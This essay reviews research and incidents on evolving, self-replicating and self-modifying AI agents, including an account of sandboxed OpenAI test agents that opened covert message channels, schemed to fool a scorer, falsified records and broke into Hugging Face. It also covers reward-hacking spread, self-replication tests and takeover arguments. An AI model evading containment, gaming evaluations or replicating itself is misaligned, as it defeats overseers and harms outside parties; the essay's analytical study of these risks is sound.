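The market changed the agents' instructions but never the model. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze tested what happens when the model itself reproduces. The models were tiny, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, whereas leading models have many billions. Each carried a genome, which was a computer program that the model could write out from memory:

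```
ask the model to write out its genome
run the genome as a program, which
    builds a new model and
    trains it to write out the same genome
ask the new model for its genome, and so on
```

Offspring inherit the text of the genome, not the parent's weights. Any mistake the parent makes while writing out that text is a mutation. To show that offspring could inherit such mistakes, Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, to the genome. A harmless error in one comment appeared in all 20 of the mutant's offspring.

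To test whether selection could improve copying, Hintze deliberately started a population of 100 from a poor copier. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Every model had the same computing budget, and whatever it didn't use for its own training went to producing offspring. After 16 generations, the average model made exact copies 92% of the time. The population had nearly failed, because only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce in the first three generations after the ancestor. Two mutations then spread to every surviving lineage, one that made the models slightly larger and one that made them learn faster.

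An earlier population had died out because Hintze scored potential parents on how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce too. A mutant appeared that barely trained its offspring and so used almost no resources. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and by generation 18 no member of the population could copy itself.

Hintze also followed single lineages in which selection acted on only part of the genome. In one, the genome included a controller for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The controller played no better than chance at first and perfectly after 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 general-knowledge questions with their answers, but knowing the answers brought no advantage. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines contained errors and the lineage could answer only 84 of the questions.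 A safety rule stored in a genome like this would presumably decay in the same way unless breaking it reduced the number of offspring.

### Why populations that copied weights failed

Training a new model for every birth takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome. The model wrote a short program that copied its weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as its offspring. The program also contained a controller for the block game, and models with better controllers were more likely to become parents. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. On average, the surviving models handled 57% to 60% of the blocks correctly, up from 50% at the start, and then stopped improving.

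At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. The same weights produced both the controller and the copying code, and the copying code made up about 70% of the text. Most mutations that changed the text therefore damaged the copying code. Broken copiers accumulated faster than selection could remove them, a process biologists call mutational meltdown.

Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. Each population independently evolved models that wrote a "#" partway through the line of code that changed the weights. Python treats everything after a "#" as a comment, so the program copied the weights without altering them. A model that copied itself perfectly had no broken offspring, so its descendants took over and could no longer adapt.

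Organisms that never mutated also won Clune and colleagues' contests in Avida, but the experimenters had supplied those organisms, whereas in Hintze's populations they evolved. Hintze then tried to prevent this by not letting any model identical to its parent reproduce. All 80 populations run under this rule died out.

AI systems that copy their weights might still be able to evolve. These models had about 11,000 weights, and random changes were their only source of variation. Hintze suggests that a model could instead copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of text that it also inherits and varies. Nobody appears to have tested this. The block-catching lineage succeeded partly because it concentrated its mutations on the controller and left most of the copying code alone, and a capable model could do something similar on purpose.

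Hintze also tried the first method on a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters, using text the model wrote to train a new one. The offspring learned to copy the genome almost perfectly, but after two or three days on a single processor, its scores on standard tests were only about a third as far above chance as its parent's. Producing 100 better copies would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years. That is too slow for a hobbyist, but a company with thousands of processors could do it much faster.

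All the small models ran in a sandbox without network access. They could write only to their own folders and could not start other processes. The paper does not report any escapes, but models this small could do little except copy themselves and play the block game.

### Agents that modify themselves

Existing agents are more likely to change by accumulating notes and tools than by building new models. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of change can make agents less safe. A coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

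That comparison can't show whether the cause was the content of the notes or the longer prompt. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%, which suggests that how the agent interpreted the notes was part of the problem.

The timing of the decline depended on what was changing. When models trained on data they had generated themselves, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent that learned from memory seemed stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. According to its records, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning of this, although this was one simulated agent, which the team tested on only ten queries at a time.

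Shao and colleagues also examined a search for better ways to organise an agent's work. After 20 rounds of changes, the best version wrote three answers to each problem and combined them. The share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing about this design looks dangerous. The step that combined the answers tended to favour the most detailed one, which was often the most harmful when the request was harmful.

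*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) added a better control by pairing each agent that could change itself with a twin that couldn't, and giving both the same personal-assistant tasks. In 720 later tests, the agents that had changed completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, for example by disclosing private information or skipping a confirmation, while the twins never did.

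The figure of zero is misleading on its own, because Das and colleagues used an automated search for tests that the changed agent would fail and its twin would pass. Across all the tests the search tried, the changed agents failed 32% of the time and their twins 24%. The difference was much too large to be due to chance, but these rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in normal use.

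Changes to tools led to more failures than changes to memory or instructions. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked to, so later uses exposed them by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read one model's reasoning for signs of harmful behavior. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to memory or instructions, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. If the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning for calling it can show no sign of a problem.

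These declines may not reverse on their own. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents that learned from experience as they worked, and retested them every 20 steps. Attacks on the agents became much more successful early on and stayed that way. None of the models recovered its original level of safety, and safety kept falling in runs of more than 800 steps.

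Researchers often call such agents "self-evolving", but a single agent that rewrites its notes has no offspring or competitors. The search over ways of organising work is closer to evolution, because it builds new versions from old ones and keeps the best. A company could easily add this missing step to the others by copying its most productive agent along with its notes and tools. Whatever the agent had picked up would then become heritable variation. The changed agents in *SEABench* completed more tasks than their twins, so a company that selected for completed tasks would probably have kept them along with their unsafe habits.

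### Cheating that spreads by imitation

A trait can also pass between agents without any agent being copied. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions forbade writing code that gave the wrong answer just to pass the test, and Vaid counted this as cheating.

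When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid randomly varied what agents saw in several other experiments, usually by planting a real cheat in the record, so seeing the cheat clearly caused most of the difference.

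Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, another model reviewed the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. Agents seem to treat an acceptance label as permission, but the code also shows them a method that works. Agents also cheated more after seeing honest attempts fail. When they saw six honest teammates fail the test and no cheating, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

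Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Nothing carried an acceptance label, and one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. This comparison is weaker evidence of imitation than the planted records, since some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In the networks that worked on a different problem, no agent copied the planted cheat.

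Models also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general are immune to copying cheats.

The cheat multiplied as agents wrote their own versions of it. These versions varied, and the labels made some more likely to spread than others. Biologists and anthropologists study similar processes in people as cultural evolution. The agents themselves did not reproduce. The experimenters created every agent, the weights stayed fixed, and cheating did not earn an agent any successors.

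Imitation can spread a trait much faster than inheritance. In a team of 16, one accepted cheat is visible to 15 teammates, and if 94% of them copy it, there will be about 14 new cheaters after one round. In the arithmetic market, silence could spread only when an agent went bankrupt and a quiet one supplied its replacement, which happened about twice per round. A trait can also spread by imitation without helping its carriers survive, as long as other agents can see it and, on average, more than one of them copies it from each carrier.

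Cheating spreads only if agents remember what they saw. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%, barely above the 32%. So the habit mostly ended with the conversation. It would last longer in a population with a permanent shared record, because each new agent could learn it from the record.

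Warnings slowed the spread of cheating if they came early. After an honest agent used the team chat to point out the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

### Simulated societies

Vaid's agents worked on one narrow task for a few rounds. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom and time. They built five virtual towns with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, lasting memories and access to live news, and they could vote on new laws. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

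Each of the first four towns used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table shows how many agents survived in the single-model towns, and what percentage of each model's actions were thefts, assaults or arson:

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes among its own kind | Crimes in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
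| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Grok town died out within four days. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most deceptions that the researchers could confirm from the records. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had no credits left and needed help, although the accounts showed it still had some.

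Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. The drop in the Grok agents' crime rate fits this conclusion, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents. The Claude agents' increase was three crimes in more than 8,000 actions. These figures come from one representative run per town. The researchers say repeated runs ended in broadly the same way, although the numbers differed.

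The agents in this project could die, but none was born, so no survivor passed anything on to a successor. They therefore did not evolve in the sense used in digital evolution, although the people behind the project said they had time to "evolve distinct personality traits and behaviors", according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. The agents could vote to create new members. The mixed town approved one, and the survivors wrote it a letter of welcome, but it never appeared.

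The towns also produced less novelty than the agents' freedom might suggest. Agents could write new tools and, with the town's approval, make them available to everyone. Across all five towns they added two, which they used nine times in total. They also wrote hundreds of public posts and dozens of laws, but the study did not measure whether any were new and instructive to an observer.

### Tests of self-replication

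In all these experiments, people or their software provided the mechanism for making new agents. Other researchers test whether an agent could make a working copy of itself without that help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the success rate on its simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute had found no evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously.

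RepliBench, a set of tests from UK AISI, divides replication into separate tasks and runs them in a sandbox with simulated services. According to UK AISI, a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate by itself, but one that can do each task might still fail to combine them.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests of the whole process in a contained environment. One model with publicly available weights refused in most runs, but it produced a working copy of itself in 9 of the 47 runs (19%) where it didn't refuse. A smaller model never succeeded.

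Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. They are rating the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models can replicate, and their review covers systems only up to mid-2025. The more recent tests make it hard to argue that current models cannot replicate at all, at least under favourable conditions.

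Exact copying of weights is not evolution, but a copy could also inherit its parent's notes and instructions, and either agent could then change them. The agents' text would vary even though their weights stayed the same, much as it did in the arithmetic market. If some versions then made more copies than others, the population would meet all the conditions for evolution.

### How much evolution there was

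These designs differ in which conditions they met and in who controlled reproduction:

| Design | Copying | Heritable variation | Selection | Control of reproduction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | Yes | In prompts | By profit | Experimenters' software | 25 rounds |
| Small models with text genomes | Yes | In the text | By number of working offspring | Models wrote the genomes; the sandbox ran them and capped the population | 16 generations |
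| Small models with weight genomes | Yes | In the weights, until some populations froze | By score in the block game | Models made the copies; software chose the parents | Up to 5,000 generations |
| Self-modifying agents | Only in the search over ways of working | Changes lasted within one agent | Mostly feedback to one agent | Usually no reproduction | From 3 rounds to over 800 steps |
| Cheating teams and networks | Of cheats, not agents | In cheats, while agents could see them | By labels, in some experiments | Experimenters created every agent | Up to 5 rounds |
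| Simulated towns | None | None | Deaths only | Agents could vote for new members, but none appeared | 15 days |
| Self-replication tests | In some runs | Not part of the tests | None | The agent, inside a contained test | Separate short tests |

The market is the clearest case of evolution among capable language-model agents, and it was a breeder scenario throughout. The small models with text genomes came closest to an ecosystem scenario, because nobody scored them and their own output determined what their offspring inherited. But the sandbox carried out every birth, and Hintze could have stopped it at any time.

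None of these runs would count as open-ended. The market had a single task, and the population with fines had nearly mastered it by the final round. Longer runs alone would not necessarily help, since the populations that ran for up to 5,000 generations stalled, froze or died. The simulated towns had the richest surroundings, but agents there could not pass anything they learned to descendants.

An open-ended population would probably need inheritance, contact between agents, and an environment that keeps rewarding new abilities. Each of these experiments left out at least one of the three, often deliberately, because simpler designs make causes easier to identify. A study that combined all three would be a much better test of containment, but it would have to rely on barriers that nobody has yet tried on such a population.

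## Incidents involving groups of deployed or tested agents

In July 2026, an OpenAI cybersecurity test also became an unplanned test of real containment barriers. It involved tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

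OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account, based on six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### How the agents came to attack another company

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's developers unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

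The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from OpenAI's internal package store. They all used the same store, which did not hide one user's activity from another. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

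Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that a second check would read their records and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

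This search led to the attack. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online, and the next day the group broke into the company's systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

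Containment of behaviour and containment of effects both failed. Containment of code seems to have held for the models themselves, since neither account describes an agent copying its model to an outside computer, but scripts the agents had written ran on Hugging Face's systems.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI, however, says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

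More published evidence supports METR's reading, but Wijk and colleagues did not check the sorting carefully and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The motive matters because keeping answers off the internet would have removed much of the temptation if the agents wanted answers, but would have done little if they wanted to understand the scorer.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did so. Yet the group enforced some limits. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

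### Three parallels with digital evolution

The agents in July were trying to exploit their evaluation, as GenProg's programs did when they deleted the target files. Evolved programs can only exploit a test that runs, because selection responds to real scores, but these agents worked against a check they had only read about. Securing the real scorer may therefore not be enough for agents that reason, because their beliefs about the scorer also affect what they do.

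The package store was an unplanned channel, much like the circuit-board tracks that one evolved circuit used as a radio aerial. Closing it did not stop the agents from exchanging messages for long. They had been leaving each other notes in the store since May. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and blocked some of the ways of using it. Scientific American reports that the agents then re-created the message board by another method. They did so twice on 8 July, and the agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two independent inventions in one day suggest that the idea came easily to these models.

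Interaction between the agents also produced behavior that nobody had designed, as it did in Tierra. Unlike Tierra's programs, which mostly exploited each other, the agents in July mostly helped each other. Some that were running out of budget risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only the others could use. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that took from the group without contributing, whereas cheaters soon appeared among the cooperating programs in Tierra.

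If OpenAI had bred new agents from the highest-scoring ones, such sacrifices might have become rarer, because the agents that made them would have left fewer successors. The agents were probably willing to help because about 95% of them ran the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate, among other things. Agents also saw what their peers were doing and joined in, as in Vaid's controlled experiments on cheating, but here there was no comparison group of similar agents that couldn't see their peers' behavior.

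### Reasoning instead of generations

The main difference from digital evolution is that these agents pursued a task by reasoning about it and were not the product of selection over generations. Evolution isn't needed to explain any of the episode, which lasted less than a week. OpenAI's software started every agent, and no agent got more successors by joining the board.

Agents passed notes and conventions to one another. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a later agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to organise work involving hundreds of others. But the later agent existed because OpenAI had launched another attempt at the task, not because the first had done well. One agent also set up a personal inbox after seeing another agent's, which was seven minutes old. This was imitation, and it did not affect how many agents with or without inboxes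 there would be.

On 19 July, agents found material that earlier agents, running a different model, had left in the package store, and used it to regain administrator access. A group can therefore build up abilities across separate runs even when later agents aren't descended from earlier ones, and stopping the agents doesn't remove what they have left behind.

The closest thing to selection happened earlier, during training. OpenAI found cases in which the model that drove the attack had earned reward after probing systems it was not supposed to touch. Such probing became more common over one of the model's training runs. OpenAI says that training also reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not allowed to share, rose sharply.

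Every agent that later ran on the model inherited what the model had learned. This resembles a breeder scenario in which the breeder accidentally rewards the wrong trait. But as in Google's training run, the reward changed one model rather than the make-up of a population. The individual cases make it likely that the reward caused the rising trend, but a trend in one run cannot prove it.

### OpenClaw agents that rewrite their instructions

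OpenClaw agents work on people's own devices and accounts, so their failures happen outside the laboratory. One agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, according to *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper that described the deleted inbox. Two weeks passed before anyone noticed that the agent's behaviour had changed.

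These two cases are thinly sourced. For the configuration file, Sheth and colleagues cite a CrewClaw post about how to set permissions for OpenClaw agents, which is not an incident investigation. For the inbox, they cite an article by Julia Flynn in the San Francisco Standard, but another passage about the same incident has a question mark in place of a citation. They give no logs for either case.

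OpenClaw's design makes the first story plausible. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an agent can edit the plain-text files that shape its behaviour, and OpenClaw adds those files to the agent's prompt when the agent wakes up. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* confirms that scheduled jobs keep running after the original chat has ended. So an instruction added at night would still be there the next day, and anyone who copied the agent with its files would copy the instruction too.

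That is one condition for evolution, but the account gives no evidence of the others, namely that anyone copied this agent or that the added instructions would have made copying more likely. The inbox case is even further from evolution, since the agent lost an instruction and passed nothing on. Willison (2026) describes another incident that is also further from evolution, in which a single agent that appeared to run on OpenClaw published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had turned down its proposed change.

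Selection is more likely among skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extend what an OpenClaw agent can do. Users share thousands of them online. According to Sheth and colleagues, some skills let agents change their own prompts and memory without asking. People copy the skills they like, so useful or merely attractive ones could spread and accumulate changes. But this would be selection of skills, not agents, and none of these accounts records which skills descended from which and why people installed them, so they can't show that it has happened.

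### Drift on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its population grows because people send agents there, although it looks like a natural ecosystem. Willison explains that an owner sends an agent by telling it to read and follow a file of instructions.

The site's size and makeup are uncertain. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents and describes the site as free of human users. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed posts and comments from only about 185,000 active agents and notes a debate about whether humans are present there. People may therefore be responsible for some of the apparent agent behaviour.

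*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured drift among 148,000 agents during the site's first month. The study used a language model to score how similar in meaning each agent's posts and comments were to its self-description. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average of this score fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh.

This is a small change from a starting point that was already close to chance. When the team paired descriptions with content from random agents, the median similarity was 0.491. They counted a post as a real match only if it scored higher than 95% of these random pairings. Just 5.8% of the actual posts did, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Most agents hardly followed their descriptions to begin with, so this result is weak evidence about whether agents drift away from instructions they do follow, such as safety rules.

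Feng and colleagues also found that agents strayed further from their descriptions after their most popular post, and suggest that upvotes shift behaviour. But the agents' similarity to their descriptions was already falling over time, so comparing them before and after that post can't separate the effect of the votes from the general decline.

The clearest example of something spreading on Moltbook was a fixed post template for trading a digital token. Posts using it made up 57% of posts in the dataset, and on 9 February they numbered 356,389, or 96% of that day's posts. This looks a little like a self-copier taking over a world of random programs, but Feng and colleagues do not establish whether agents copied the template from each other or followed orders from owners who wanted the tokens.

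A popular post on Moltbook does not create more agents, even if other agents did copy it. To show that agents there evolve, researchers would need to know whose instructions owners reuse when they set up new agents, and whether popularity affects that choice. That evidence is missing. There may also be little interaction for selection to act on. Nearly two thirds of posts received no comments, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site looks like social media but lacks sustained exchange.

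### Incomplete records and missing comparisons

An incident report can show that a failure is possible under real conditions, including ones that no experimenter would think to test. In June, for example, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its internal network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. An experiment on agents alone would not have revealed this weakness in the human response.

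The records of the July incident are unusually detailed, but they have gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the records contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to spot. The text was far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. This was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

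OpenAI also had a lot of control over what outsiders could learn. It chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the METR report, although Wijk and colleagues say they note every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

OpenAI's account developed over time. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes its July statement, which called the more capable of the two models "pre-release". The August report says that OpenAI never intended to release it. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) pointed out that in late July Hugging Face, the victim, had published far more than OpenAI. The fuller August report included embarrassing facts, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on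 how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) used it to show that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. But companies may know of other incidents they haven't disclosed.

Incidents also lack a comparison group. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, but METR's records cover only those that found the board, so the records can't show what the others did differently. OpenAI's data allow a limited comparison. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. Both findings support the view that persistence at impossible tasks drove the incident, but neither comes from a controlled experiment.

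OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This was closer to a controlled experiment, so it is better evidence of a cause than the account of the incident, though it applies only to the conditions OpenAI tried.

Counting incidents would not show how often any one barrier fails, because incidents can have quite different causes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped such incidents together even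 though they involved different failures.

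## The dispute over the comparison with evolving organisms

No incident so far shows AI agents evolving outside human control, so predictions of what would happen if they did must rely partly on comparisons. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in PNAS in April 2026, distinguishes breeder from ecosystem scenarios and compares evolving AI with bacteria, pests and parasites. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that dogs and crops are closer comparisons, because people still decide which AI systems to copy.

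### The argument from biology

The argument of *Evolvable AI* runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are acquiring everything that evolution needs, namely copying, heredity, variation and selection.
2. Unless people's control over the reproduction of these systems is perfect, it will select for whatever escapes that control.
3. AI systems can pass on improvements they acquire and can change themselves by design, so they may evolve much faster than organisms.
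4. Evolving AI could therefore become dangerous before it is as intelligent as people.

The evidence for the first step comes from methods already in use. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper cites systems that improve prompts by repeated variation and selection. It also cites ways of merging models or adding small sets of weights to them, which let useful changes carry over to later versions. But according to the paper, people still maintain these systems, and known agents can't yet fully replicate.

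Antibiotic resistance is the main analogy for the second step. The press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also mentions pesticides. A treatment that kills most of a population leaves behind the individuals it affects least, and they produce the next generation.

Suppose a million rogue agents are copying themselves across the internet, and 100 of them have a heritable change that makes them harder to find. Each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary agents but only half of the hard-to-find ones, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of hard-to-find agents to ordinary ones by 50, so the hard-to-find type makes up about 0.5% of the population after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three.

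This calculation assumes that the agents copy themselves between sweeps. If people do the copying, they can restore a version saved before the change appeared, which a doctor treating an infection can't do.

Control may not have to be perfect, because a population can die out before it evolves a way around it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the paper's argument that attempted control will select for ways around it unless it is 100% efficient. That may be true, but if each agent leaves ten copies and defenders remove 95% of them, every generation is half the size of the last. A population that began with 1,000 agents would make only about 20,000 copies in total, so an escape mutation that arises once in a million copies would probably never occur. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, but it helped to eradicate the disease. This argument is less reassuring about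 agents that can work out how defenders detect them, because they might find a way around far more often than once in a million copies.

The third step concerns speed. Most organisms have to wait for a useful mutation, but bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the paper's suggestion that a language model could do something similar, by predicting what it needs in order to replicate and then finding code that meets that need. Agents can pass on notes and tools this way. New weights are slower to produce. Hintze found that a fairly small language model took days to train one offspring, which performed poorly.

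A replicator can be dangerous without intelligence. The rabies virus has none, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The press release adds that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will eventually divert some that people need to survive. This conclusion seems too quick, because weeds and bacteria also compete with people for resources and do a lot of damage without threatening human survival. How many resources an AI system could take matters more than whether it can replicate.

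Evolution might not set AI against people. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* explores whether humans and AI could together become a new unit of selection. If selection acted on such pairs, an AI system that harmed its human partner would tend to reduce its own success.

### Tierra and Avida as evidence

The abstract of *Evolvable AI* refers to "decades of digital evolution experiments" and claims that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. The paper's main example is Tierra. The paper also uses experiments in which Avida organisms evolved alongside parasites, and the conflict repeatedly led them to evolve more complex functions.

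Parasites kept appearing in new runs of Tierra, which gives some support to the word "reliably". But those parasites needed to run their neighbours' code, which the standard version of Avida doesn't allow. How much cheating evolves therefore depends partly on what members of a population can do to each other, which the designers of an agent system can partly control.

The digital evidence also supports only part of the conclusion. Tierra's programs exploited other programs, so evidence that evolving AI would manipulate *people* has to come from biological cases such as rabies, or from the behaviour of current chatbots. Tierra is good evidence that cheating can evolve without anyone designing it, but not that the cheats would then escape, since none did.

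### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, made an earlier version of the argument that doesn't depend on any agents escaping. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that ordinary competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures and leave natural selection as a dominant force in AI development. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential agents will probably have little motivation to cooperate with people.

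One of Hendrycks's examples compares an agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law undetected when that would be profitable. If it therefore earns more, rival companies will copy it. Meanwhile, after months without an obvious mistake, companies drop human checks to save money. A careful developer can't prevent this by building an altruistic agent, because less altruistic ones will outcompete it.

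Whether the less scrupulous agent earns more depends on how often it gets caught and what the consequences are. Hendrycks accounts for this by assuming that the fines it risks would be smaller than its profits. Law enforcement and customers could therefore change which agents succeed, but only by responding to misconduct they can detect.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve quickly, since agents might modify their code hundreds or thousands of times per hour. But each change counts as a generation of selection only if something determines whether it leads to more copies, and a company can't find out in a few seconds whether a new version keeps its customers.

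The closest experimental test of the mechanism is Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, in which cheap wrong answers were more profitable than correct ones. It did not test selfishness, because the agents had no chance to lie for advantage, gain power or resist replacement.

### Domestication as a rival comparison

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. They argue that this doesn't tell us much, because dog breeding meets them too. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as a matter of degree. A process becomes less typically Darwinian as more foresight guides it, as changes get larger, and as more traits pass between unrelated lineages. AI development has all three to a large degree, since engineers redesign whole systems and companies borrow each other's ideas. The traits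 AI systems develop then depend mostly on what people select for, which could be docility.

On this view, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs that attack people usually don't get to breed, but people have bred some dogs for aggression towards other animals, so the result of domestication depends on what the breeders want.

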